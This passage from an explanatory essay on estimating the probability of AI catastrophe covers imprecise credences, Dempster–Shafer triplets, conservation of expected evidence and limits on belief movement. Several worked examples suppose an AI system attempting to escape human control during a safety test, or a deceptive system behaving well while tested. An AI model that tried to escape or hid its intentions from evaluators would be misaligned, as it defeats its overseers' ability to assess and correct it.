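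For the same reason, a range has no single expected direction of change. Suppose the most optimistic member of a committee puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% and the most pessimistic puts it at 30%. A safety test is about to show whether an AI system tries to escape human control. Both think the probability of an attempt is 80% if the world is heading for catastrophe and 20% if it isn't. The optimist's overall probability of an attempt is then 23%, and the pessimist's is 38%.

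| | Now | After an attempt | After no attempt | Average the optimist expects | Average the pessimist expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's credence | 5% | 17% | 1.3% | 5% | 7.4% |
| Pessimist's credence | 30% | 63% | 9.7% | 22% | 30% |

Neither the optimist nor the pessimist expects their own credence to change on average, but the optimist expects the top of the range to fall and the pessimist expects the bottom to rise. The committee would need a single probability for the test result to say which way the whole range should move, and it doesn't have one.

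Dilation is less damaging than it first looks. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that learning can make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories. Dilation can also be sensible, for example when a forecaster's range widens after learning that the outcome depends on a secret military project. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether a different rule for revising credences, or a limit on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, could prevent dilation.

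A range that is too wide has the opposite problem, because evidence can't narrow it. If the members' credences in catastrophe cover everything from 0 to 1, they still do after any evidence short of proof, since Bayes' rule leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and the updated credences still fill the space between. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Hinton's range of 1% to 99%, by contrast, would change to about 9% to 99.9% after evidence ten times as probable with a catastrophe ahead as without one.

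### Possibilities nobody has thought of

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live, but can't list all the consequences of their actions. To prefer one action on these grounds, they need a reason to expect better total consequences from it. DiGiovanni argues that when their understanding is too coarse, the expected value of an action is an interval. One action is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details.

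Suppose the foreseen effects of an AI safety project are worth +2, and the effects nobody has thought of are worth anything from −5 to +5. The total is between −3 and +7, so the project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. DiGiovanni thinks every choice looks like this from an impartial point of view, and concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to another.

A natural objection is that unknown effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad doesn't make the good and the bad exactly equal, and that discovering one new effect should change what we expect of the others. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes perfect balance, but it doesn't show that the interval has to be wide enough to outweigh the +2. DiGiovanni grants that disagreement about this step is partly due to different intuitions.

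His critics have attacked other steps. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects his argument because it relies on imprecise credences. The post links to Elga's paper of the same title. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can have reasons based on consequences to prefer an action even if its expected value isn't better on every reasonable estimate.

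DiGiovanni's argument is about the total value of actions, so a person could accept all of it and still have a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe. They could also still oppose the catastrophe, since DiGiovanni leaves room for other values, such as compassion. But unforeseen possibilities also affect p(doom). Someone who adds up the routes to catastrophe they can think of will get too low a total if there are others, and someone who counts only the safeguards they can think of may get too high a probability.

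### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes measuring ignorance separately. In its main example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so at most four could have stars, and the *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who wants a probability might guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3.

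Lohn writes such a state of evidence as a triplet that adds up to 1:

[certainty for, certainty against, ignorance] = [C, N, I].

For the die, it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. These measures come from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. For the die, they match the lowest and highest possible chances of a star. Sets of probabilities can to some extent cover such theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability after someone combines conflicting evidence.

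Lohn applies the triplets to the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25%. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is only a possibility. Lohn thinks the groups' arguments suggest different levels of Belief.

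The conversion from a triplet to a probability is the weakest part of the brief. Lohn uses C/(C + N), which leaves out the ignorance. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], that gives 0.001/0.004 = 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. With a one-to-three balance of evidence, Lohn's formula gives 25% whether the evidence covers 0.4% of the question or all of it.

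In a footnote, Lohn says that ignorance effectively works as a starting probability of 50%. This makes sense if we treat 0.001 and 0.003 as the probabilities of the evidence with and without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule then lowers a starting credence of 50% to 25%, but it also lowers one of 1% to 0.34%. So the triplet doesn't determine a probability without a starting credence, and people disagree about what that should be.

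High Plausibility also needs careful interpretation. Lohn suggests that large numbers could motivate more aggressive policy. The 99.7% Plausibility of catastrophe in this triplet sounds alarming, but the Plausibility of no catastrophe is even higher, at 99.9%.

### Combining two experts

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. An analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so Belief is 0.32 and Plausibility is 1.

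Suppose instead that each expert's remaining weight goes to there being no catastrophe. The experts then agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. They conflict on the other 0.29. Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also tries a case in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves 70% of each expert's weight to ignorance.

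| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Mixed, with 30% reliability | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Mixed, with 30% reliability | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure, which is correct if both started at 50% and then saw separate evidence against catastrophe. But if both started at 10%, and separate evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, then by Bayes' rule someone with all the evidence should be at about 28%, higher than either. If the experts have read the same articles, neither result is right, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, called logarithmic pooling. With 30% reliability it gives a Belief of 5.2%.

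He concedes that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming. An example modelled on one by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrates this. One expert gives 99% to AI killing everyone and 1% to AI permanently ruling over people. Another gives 99% to AI staying harmless and 1% to permanent rule. Only permanent rule gets weight from both experts, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance.

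Lohn also concedes that the new measures are no easier to obtain than probabilities, since both are "attempts to quantify the unknowable". The new measures might even be less accurate, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main aim is to communicate risk better.

### What a decision-maker can do with each format

Suppose a ministry is considering the halt, which is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. Its advisers could report the probability in any of these ways.

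| What the advisers report | What the ministry can conclude |
|---|---|
| 5% | Halt |
| A 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 45.5% | The average is 5%, so halt, unless research can quickly show which risk is real |
| Between 0.5% and 45.5%, without weights | Halt if it judges by the worst case; no verdict if every estimate has to agree |
| Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 90% | Halt if it splits the ignorance evenly (45%); don't halt if it drops the ignorance (1%) |

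The ministry can make the decision with either of the first two formats, and the second also shows what research would be worth. With a range, the decision depends on how cautious the ministry wants to be. Giving a range is useful if the advisers really have no weights, but evasive if they have weights and don't disclose them. The triplet leaves the ministry with the most work, because it has to decide how to treat the ignorance before it can compare anything with 2%.

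Lohn's mathematics is more ambitious than his recommendation, which is that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask, as two separate questions, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. An adviser can answer both questions in words. A ministry told "5%, with a few worrying experiments as evidence for catastrophe and almost no evidence against it" can still compare the 5% with its threshold, and it also knows which evidence to ask for next.

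## Whether you should be equally likely to move up or down

A ministry that acts on a credence of 5% in AI catastrophe will want to know how that credence is likely to change. A reasonable person doesn't expect their credence to rise or fall on average, but they can still be very confident that it will rise, or that it will fall. Many people think a reasonable credence must be as likely to rise as to fall, because if they thought they would probably raise it next year, they would already have grounds for raising it now. This is close to the correct principle, which is about the average change rather than the chance of a rise.

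### Why the average change is zero

Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and let E be some evidence that a person may or may not come across in the next year. Since they either come across it or don't, the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(E) × P(H | E), and the other part splits in the same way. So

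P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

This is the weighted-average rule from the example of the late bus. If the person revises by Bayes' rule, P(H | E) is the credence they will hold if they find the evidence, and P(H | not E) is the credence they will hold if they don't. The right-hand side is therefore their expected future credence, the average of the credences they might later hold, each weighted by how likely they think it is. The left-hand side is their credence today. The proof works for any number of possible findings, with one term for each.

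Yudkowsky calls this result "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay of that name. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation, and they call a sequence of credences that obeys it a martingale. The proof assumes that people forget nothing and revise by Bayes' rule, which they don't always do.

A reference page with the same title as Yudkowsky's essay, the Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, rearranges the equation to compare the two possible changes:

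P(E) × (the rise after E) = P(not E) × (the fall after not E).

The optimist from the previous example, who was waiting for the result of a safety test, had a credence of 5% in catastrophe. The optimist saw a 23% chance that the AI system would attempt to escape, which would raise the credence by 12.4 points, and a 77% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower the credence by 3.7 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives about 2.85 points in both directions, so the average change is zero, even though the optimist is more than three times as likely to move down as up.

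"Not E" means not observing E, but it is easy to misread as observing the opposite. Abram Demski points out this difference in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). Suppose a company would announce an escape attempt by one of its models but would never announce that a model had behaved well. An announcement should then raise people's credence in danger. To balance this, each month without an announcement should lower their credence slightly, even though nobody has published any good news.

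### Direction and size

The equation fixes the chance of a rise only once we know how large the rises and falls would be. If a credence is certain to move, and its average rise would be R and its average fall F, then

chance of a rise = F / (R + F).

The chance of a rise is 50% only when R and F are equal. If the possible rise is nine times as large as the possible fall, the chance is 10%.

Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a perfectly reliable source will tell them tomorrow whether it will. There is a 90% chance that their credence falls by 10 points, to 0, and a 10% chance that it rises by 90 points, to 100%. The average change is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0. A rise and a fall would be equally likely here only if their credence were 50%. So if rises and falls always had to be equally likely, we would need a credence of 50% in anything we were about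 to find out, including whether a die will land on six.

At the other end of the scale, Demski gives the example of someone who is nearly sure of a universal law that a single counterexample would refute. Each time they look and find none, they should become a little more confident. They can be at least as sure that their confidence will rise as they are that the law is true, because if it is true they will never find a counterexample. Demski adds that "you can't predict the direction" is often approximately true, and exactly true when a person starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

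The Alignment Forum page gets the equation right and concludes from it that anyone who can anticipate moving in a particular direction should "just go ahead and update now". This advice is sound if "anticipate" means "expect on average", because there is then a definite number to move to and no reason to move again afterwards. Taken literally, it is wrong. The person at 10% who is about to learn the truth anticipates a fall with 90% confidence, so they go down to 5%. Now they anticipate a fall with 95% confidence, so they go down again. They can stop only at 0, where they are certain that there will be no catastrophe, despite having received no evidence.

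A share price can be more likely to rise than to fall, even though it may seem that investors would already have bought any share that will probably go up. Investors also care about how far the price might move in each direction. A comment under the blog post *is metaculus slow to update* describes a company whose shares trade at $100 until a buyer offers $200 for each. The price jumps to about $170 and then climbs slowly to $200 as the purchase date approaches. If the shares would return to $100 if the deal collapsed, a price of $170 implies a 70% chance that it goes through (ignoring interest). Someone who buys at $170 has a 70% chance of gaining $30 and a 30% chance of losing $70. Since 0.7 × 30 equals 0.3 × 70, their expected profit is zero, even though the price will probably rise.

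Mathematical models of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, use the same condition. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) requires the price to be a martingale, which means its expected change is always zero. The strength of the price's reaction to news is a separate part of the model and can depend on the price and the time left.

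### The average and the balance point

Some people choose a probability by trying numbers until they find one from which they feel equally likely to move up or down. This gives them the median of their possible future credences, which can be far from the average.

Suppose someone expects to know much more about AI in five years. They think that their credence in catastrophe will then be 2%, 10% or 60%, with these chances:

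| Credence in five years | Chance | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 40% | 4 points |
| 60% | 10% | 6 points |

Someone with a credence of 5% might expect it to move to 2% with probability 50%, to 10% with probability 40%, or to 60% with probability 10%. They are equally likely to move down or up, but the same would be true from any other credence between 2% and 10%, so this test can't identify the right one. The only credence consistent with their expectations is the probability-weighted average of the three outcomes, which is (0.5 × 2%) + (0.4 × 10%) + (0.1 × 60%) = 11%.

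Someone can be 90% sure that their credence will be lower in five years without having a reason to lower it now. Suppose their credence is 11%, with a 50% chance of falling by 9 points, a 40% chance of falling by 1 point, and a 10% chance of rising by 49 points. The possible falls contribute −4.9 points to the average change and the possible rise contributes +4.9, so their expected credence in five years is still 11%.

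To see why 5% is a mistake, imagine 1,000 unrelated questions on which this person has the same expectations, and suppose their later credences are well calibrated. They will end up at 2% on 500 of the questions, and 10 of those events will happen. They will end up at 10% on another 400, and 40 of those will happen. They will end up at 60% on the remaining 100, and 60 of those will happen. That makes 110 events in total, whereas someone who said 5% on every question would have expected 50.

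The same person would also make bad bets. Ignoring the problem of collecting the money, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe will be worth $2, $10 or $60 to them in five years, or $11 on average. If they treat their credence as 5%, they will sell the ticket today for $6, which is $5 less than they themselves expect it to be worth in five years.

Here the balance point is too low because a small chance of very alarming evidence raises the average. This is common for someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, because their credence has much more room to rise than to fall. But in some of the examples below, the balance point is too high.

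### "I could go either way"

People also mistakenly infer a credence of 50% from "I could go either way." The phrase can mean that the speaker wouldn't be surprised by either outcome, doesn't know what to think, or might raise or lower their credence, none of which implies 50%.

Both outcomes are possible at any credence strictly between 0 and 1, and at any such credence a rise can be as likely as a fall. Someone at 10% might be equally likely to move to 7% or 13%, and someone at 1% might be equally likely to move to 0.5% or 1.5%. A credence of 50% doesn't imply that a rise and a fall are equally likely. A person at 50% might have a 90% chance of rising to 55% and a 10% chance of falling to 5%, since 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 5 = 50.

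Survey researchers have found that many people who answer "50%" don't mean it as a number. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, discuss studies in which suspiciously many people gave that answer when asked for a probability. They attribute this to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which comes to mind unprompted and expresses uncertainty about how to answer more than a probability of one half.

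In a later study, *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman 2012), 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. They were more likely to say "don't know" about an answer of 50% than about other answers. The "don't know" answers were also less closely related to the respondents' age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they contained less information about the actual risk. The study linked the use of 50% to low education and low numeracy, so the result may not carry over to AI researchers. But AI researchers have no equivalent of age and illness to base an estimate on, which may make them more tempted to say "fifty-fifty".

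Good arguments on both sides of an open question don't by themselves make the chance of catastrophe 50%. Suppose two unsettled debates about AI are independent, and each has a 50% chance of turning out badly. The probability of catastrophe is 25% if it requires both to turn out badly, and 75% if either is enough. A calculation like this might well still give Irving's "about 50%", but the fact that the debates are unsettled isn't enough to establish it.

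### GPT-6 and the river

In 2023, when GPT-6 was still a hypothetical future model, Joe Carlsmith used it to show how a person could coherently expect to become more worried. Imagine someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, their credence in AI catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Their credence today should be

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42.

So they have an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32 if GPT-6 disappoints. They will most likely end up at 50%, but moving there in advance would ignore the chance of a fall.

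Carlsmith was more concerned about people who make a different mistake. Asked in advance, they say that a scary GPT-6 would put them at only 20%, so their overall credence is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. When they see the model, they are frightened and go to 50%. Their expected future credence was 42% all along, 24 points above the 18% they started with. This breaks the principle, so at least one of the numbers has to change. They may have been too complacent in advance or may be overreacting now, and the arithmetic doesn't show which. The coherent person also had an 80% chance of moving up to 50%, so an observer who recorded only the direction of the change couldn't tell the two apart.

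People shouldn't always expect to move towards whatever they now believe. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe unlikely needn't expect to become less worried as the evidence comes in. Carlsmith gives an example of this, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace.

A woman is in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, and she won't find out how big it is until she reaches it. Her credence that she will die is 0.8 × 0.10 = 8%. After one mile, there is an 80% chance that she will have seen no sign and her credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will have seen the sign and her credence will fall to 0.

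She is therefore 92% sure that she will survive and 80% sure that she will soon be more worried. Most likely, with a probability of 72%, her credence will rise to 10% and then drop to 0 when the waterfall proves harmless. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably arrive and probably turn out safe may be in her position. They will grow more worried as it becomes clear that superintelligence is coming, and will be reassured only afterwards. This pattern depends on the order in which they learn things. If she could hear from a distance how big the waterfall is, she might be reassured much sooner.

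There is a correct version of the idea that people should expect to move towards the truth, and it too is about averages. *Modelling Information Incorporation in Markets, with Application to Detecting and Explaining Events* (2013) assumes that market prices are accurate probabilities. On that assumption, the price has no expected change before anyone knows the outcome, but in worlds where the event happens its expected change is positive, and proportional to the variance of the price. For a credence p whose future value has variance V (the average squared change), the expected changes are:

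- +V / p in worlds where the event happens
- −V / (1 − p) in worlds where it doesn't

On the river, V is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.08² = 0.0016. If the woman is going to die, her credence will rise over the first mile by 0.0016/0.08, or 2 points, because she certainly won't see a sign. If she is going to survive, it will fall on average by 0.0016/0.92, or about 0.17 points, even though there is a 78% chance that it rises. The average is negative because seeing the sign would lower her credence by 8 points, while not seeing it would raise it by only 2.

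### Credences that drift for years

Deadlines produce very predictable changes. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 believes that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year until the end of 2050, given that it hasn't done so before, and no chance afterwards. The only evidence they will get is whether it happens. There are 24 years left, so their credence is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21.4%.

After one safe year, 23 years remain, and their credence is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 20.6%. It had a 99% chance of falling by this 0.8 points and a 1% chance of rising by 78.6 points. If no catastrophe happens, their credence will fall every year and reach 0 at the end of 2050. Somebody who noticed this trend in 2030 and immediately lowered their credence to 0 would be ignoring a risk that is still 1% a year. The credence falls because fewer years remain before the end of 2050, not because AI is becoming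 safer.

A comment under *is metaculus slow to update* gives an example in which you roll a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecast whether it will land on 0 at least once. The probability starts at about 65%. As long as no 0 appears, it falls to 61% after one day, 41% after five, 10% after nine and 0% after ten. Each day until a 0 appears, there is a 90% chance that the probability will fall. About 35% of runs have no 0, and anyone who looked only at those runs would think the forecast had been too high from the start.

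With extinction, everyone who looks back is in that position. In the yearly-risk example, humanity has a 78.6% chance of surviving to 2051, and if it does, every forecaster's record will show a steady decline.

Credences can also drift upwards. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to align it first. Each year without a solution is slight evidence that they won't find one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance that they find a solution, spread evenly over the next 14 years, and a 30% chance that they never find one and a catastrophe follows. The table compares this example with the yearly risk.

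| Years that pass with no catastrophe or solution | Credence with a 1% yearly risk | Credence while waiting for a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 30% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 17.4% | 40% |
| 10 | 13.1% | 60% |

In the first year, the p(doom) of the person waiting for a solution has a 95% chance of rising by 1.6 points and a 5% chance of falling by 30. If no solution comes, it doubles over ten years. In the eleventh year there is still a 10% chance of a solution, which would take it to 0, so moving straight to 100% would be a mistake, though friends who have watched it rise may suggest this.

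*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* doesn't defend every slow rise. A person who thinks AI is safe because of one specific obstacle should make the whole revision at once if somebody removes that obstacle. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether a slow rise is justified, since people rarely publish the full reasoning behind their numbers.

### Even steps in odds are uneven in probability

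Even people who know all this can go wrong by thinking in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule is simpler in this form:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

If evidence is three times as probable when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, it triples the odds of catastrophe, whatever they were before. When pieces of evidence are independent, the factors by which they change the odds multiply, so the logarithms of those factors add. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) gives this as one of the reasons for working with log-odds. A threefold rise and a threefold fall in the odds are steps of the same length on this scale, but they are not necessarily equally likely.

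From 10%, a threefold rise takes the odds from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A threefold fall takes them to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The rise is 15 points and the fall about 6.4. If the two were equally likely, the expected future credence would be 14.3%, well above 10%. For the average to stay at 10%, the rise must have a chance of only 30%:

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 3.57% = 10%.

To see where the 30% comes from, suppose a test is equally reliable in both directions, giving a warning in 75% of worlds that are heading for catastrophe and in 25% of worlds that aren't. A warning then multiplies the odds by three, and an all-clear divides them by three. Someone at 10% thinks nine out of ten worlds are safe, so they consider an all-clear more likely than a warning. The chance of a warning is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30.

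| Credence now | After a threefold rise in odds | After a threefold fall in odds | Chance of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 25.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% | 70% |

A person below 50% who takes this test should therefore expect their log-odds to fall on average, even though their credence has no expected change. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) models prices in terms of log-odds, so it has to give the log-odds exactly the drift that leaves the probability with no drift. A commenter under *is metaculus slow to update* derives the same result and warns that if the probability is a martingale, meaning it has no expected change, the log-odds are not.

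The difference matters most to people who think about catastrophe in powers of ten, such as the Samotsvety forecaster who oscillated between 0.2% and 20%. The geometric mean, 2%, is a factor of ten from each extreme, but it equals the expected future credence only if the forecaster is ten times as likely to end up at 0.2% as at 20%.

### When a rise and a fall are about equally likely

You should be equally likely to move up or down when the possible revisions are the same size in both directions. This is true, for example, of someone at 50% who is about to learn the truth, and of someone at 10% who expects to move three points up or down.

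You should be roughly equally likely to move up or down over short periods, if the evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose each day's news either multiplies or divides your odds by 1.1. From 10%, you would move to 10.9% or 9.2%, and the chance of the rise is 48%, which is close enough to even to treat as even. Over a year of such days, the possible changes become large, and the chances of a rise and a fall become unequal again, as in the table of odds.

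Even if a credence usually changes by small amounts, it may not be equally likely to rise or fall. With a yearly risk of 1%, a person's credence falls by only about 0.002 percentage points on a typical day, but the chance that it falls is about 99.997%. The small falls are balanced by a tiny chance of catastrophe that day, which would raise the credence to 100%. The intuition that a rise and a fall are equally likely can be trusted only when there is no rare, large revision to offset the common, small ones.

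Which pattern fits AI depends on how evidence about it arrives. Thomas Kwa's post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* starts with a model in which p(doom) moves up or down by one percentage point at a time, with equal chances. A reply under the post describes the opposite extreme, in which someone puts the chance of doom at 50%, spreads it evenly over the next ten years, and learns only whether doom has happened. Their credence then falls by an average of about a tenth of a percentage point a week for as long as they survive. Kwa thinks real evidence about AI is more like the first model because it arrives steadily, as companies publish test results for new models, people try them out, and researchers later examine how they work.

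Both patterns probably apply. In any given week, test results could raise or lower a credence, while the approach of a deadline lowers it slightly. The test results may have the larger effect over that period, but the deadline can matter a lot over a decade, especially for someone whose estimate is about a particular year.

### Conservation of expected evidence as a check

A person can use the principle to check whether their credence agrees with what they expect to learn. They choose a date, list the main things they might learn by then, and write down how likely each is and what their credence would be if they learned it. The average of those credences, weighted by likelihood, should match their credence today.

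Suppose the ministry's adviser puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%. The adviser also sees a 70% chance that AI systems will outperform the best human researchers within five years, and would put catastrophe at 15% if that happened and 1% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 1 = 10.8%, so the adviser's numbers are inconsistent. Raising the 5% is the right correction only if the adviser trusts the other three numbers more. A credence can pass this test, like other tests of consistency, and still be inaccurate.

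Someone who feels that their credence will probably rise can still use that feeling, by asking what less likely evidence would cause a larger fall. The woman on the river can point to the sign, and the person in Carlsmith's example can point to a disappointing GPT-6. Someone who expects to become more worried and can't think of anything that would reassure them should probably be more worried already. How large the less likely change has to be depends on the odds of a rise versus a fall, and the same equation limits how often a small credence can grow into a large one.

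Yudkowsky's essay applies the principle to people who count every possible observation in favour of the same conclusion. It quotes Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and wrote in 1631 about how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because they believed witches pretend to be innocent. Her fear can raise the probability of guilt only if her calm would lower it.

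A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. If an AI system's attempt to escape would be evidence of danger, then its failure to try must be at least slightly reassuring, even to someone who suspects that it is hiding its intentions. That person can say the reassurance is very weak, because a deceptive system would also behave well during a test. But they can't say that good behaviour makes them more worried unless an escape attempt would make them less worried. Optimists make the same mistake if they treat a serious AI accident as proof that society notices problems in time and the absence of accidents as proof that AI is safe, because they will then become more confident whatever happens.

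*is metaculus slow to update* checks the record of a group of forecasters by testing whether one change in a forecast predicts the next. Counting rises and falls would be the wrong test. Alexander had suspected that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have momentum, so that one that has been falling tends to go on falling. If so, a reader could predict the average change from the last one, which would violate the principle. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the post found the opposite, that a forecast tended to fall the day after it rose by 1%. The suggested explanation is noise, since on a question with few forecasters a stray opinion can shift the published median until others pull it back. The questions with the most forecasts did show slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but the author wasn't fully convinced that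 it was real.

That test needs many questions, because errors in the average show up only when there are enough rare, large changes to count. A single person's p(doom) provides only one record, and ten small rises in a row could come from someone who is revising too slowly or from someone who is correctly raising their estimate as time passes without a solution.

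## How far and how often a credence should move

Conservation of expected evidence allows a credence to rise for ten years in a row, but it limits how likely a large rise can be and how much total movement a person should expect.

### The limit on large rises

Suppose someone's credence in AI catastrophe is 1%, and q is the chance that it will be at least 10% in five years. Their expected future credence is at least q × 10%, because a credence can't be below 0. It also has to equal their current credence of 1%, so q can't be more than 10%. In general, the chance that a credence will be at least x times its present value is at most 1/x.

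This argument covers a single date, but a credence could touch 10% in 2028 and fall back by 2031. The limit still holds if we ask whether the credence will *ever* reach 10%. The proof uses a theorem that Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains in terms of gambling: no rule for when to stop can make a series of fair bets profitable on average. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, and assume its holder could collect the money. Someone with a credence of 1% values the ticket at $1 and plans to sell it if its value ever reaches $10. If there were a 20% chance of that happening, the plan would bring in at least $2 on average, so the ticket would have been worth more than $1 at the start.

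The limit is easy to break without noticing. Someone might put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, give a 30% chance that AI systems will be doing most AI research by 2030, and say that they would raise their credence to 10% if that happened. The last two answers imply a credence of at least 3% today.

The same applies to people who are almost certain of doom, because their credence in *no* catastrophe is tiny and can't be likely to grow by a large factor. Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% leaves 0.01% for no catastrophe, which would have to grow a hundredfold for his p(doom) to fall to 99%.

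| Credence in catastrophe now | Later credence | Greatest possible chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 0.02% |

There is no matching limit on how likely a small credence is to halve. Someone at 10% can have a 60% chance of falling to 5%, as long as they have a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%.

A rise from 1% to 10% is also no proof of a mistake if the catastrophe never comes. Imagine 1,000 unrelated threats, each with a well-calibrated credence of 1% that moves in small steps until the truth is known. About 100 of those credences will reach 10% at some point. Ten of the 100 threats will turn out to be real and 90 won't, so about 9% of the 990 harmless threats will have caused a justified scare. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*,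 give the general formula. If a credence starts at p and the event doesn't happen, the chance that it reached y on the way is

p / (1 − p) × (1 − y) / y.

This is exact for credences that move smoothly, and an upper limit for credences that jump.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner used results of this kind to check the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during games. Unless one team starts as an overwhelming favourite, the eventual loser should reach a 90% chance of winning in about 11% of games. The forecasts for 1,832 American football games fitted the theory well. In 8,261 basketball games, the losing team's chance of winning peaked too high too often, with peaks that should occur in 5% of games occurring in 7%. The basketball forecasts may have overreacted to the score, though Pipping-Gamón and Wyner say that flaws in the published data could also explain the result.

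### The movement rule

The 1/x limit concerns a single large change. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) proved a rule about all the changes together. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the credence p is 50% and falls to 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%.

Suppose a credence moves from p to p′. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

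(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The left-hand side is the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, the person already knows 2p − 1, and p − p′ is zero on average by conservation of expected evidence. So the two quantities on the left must be equal on average. The same holds for every later change, and adding them up gives the movement rule:

expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p).

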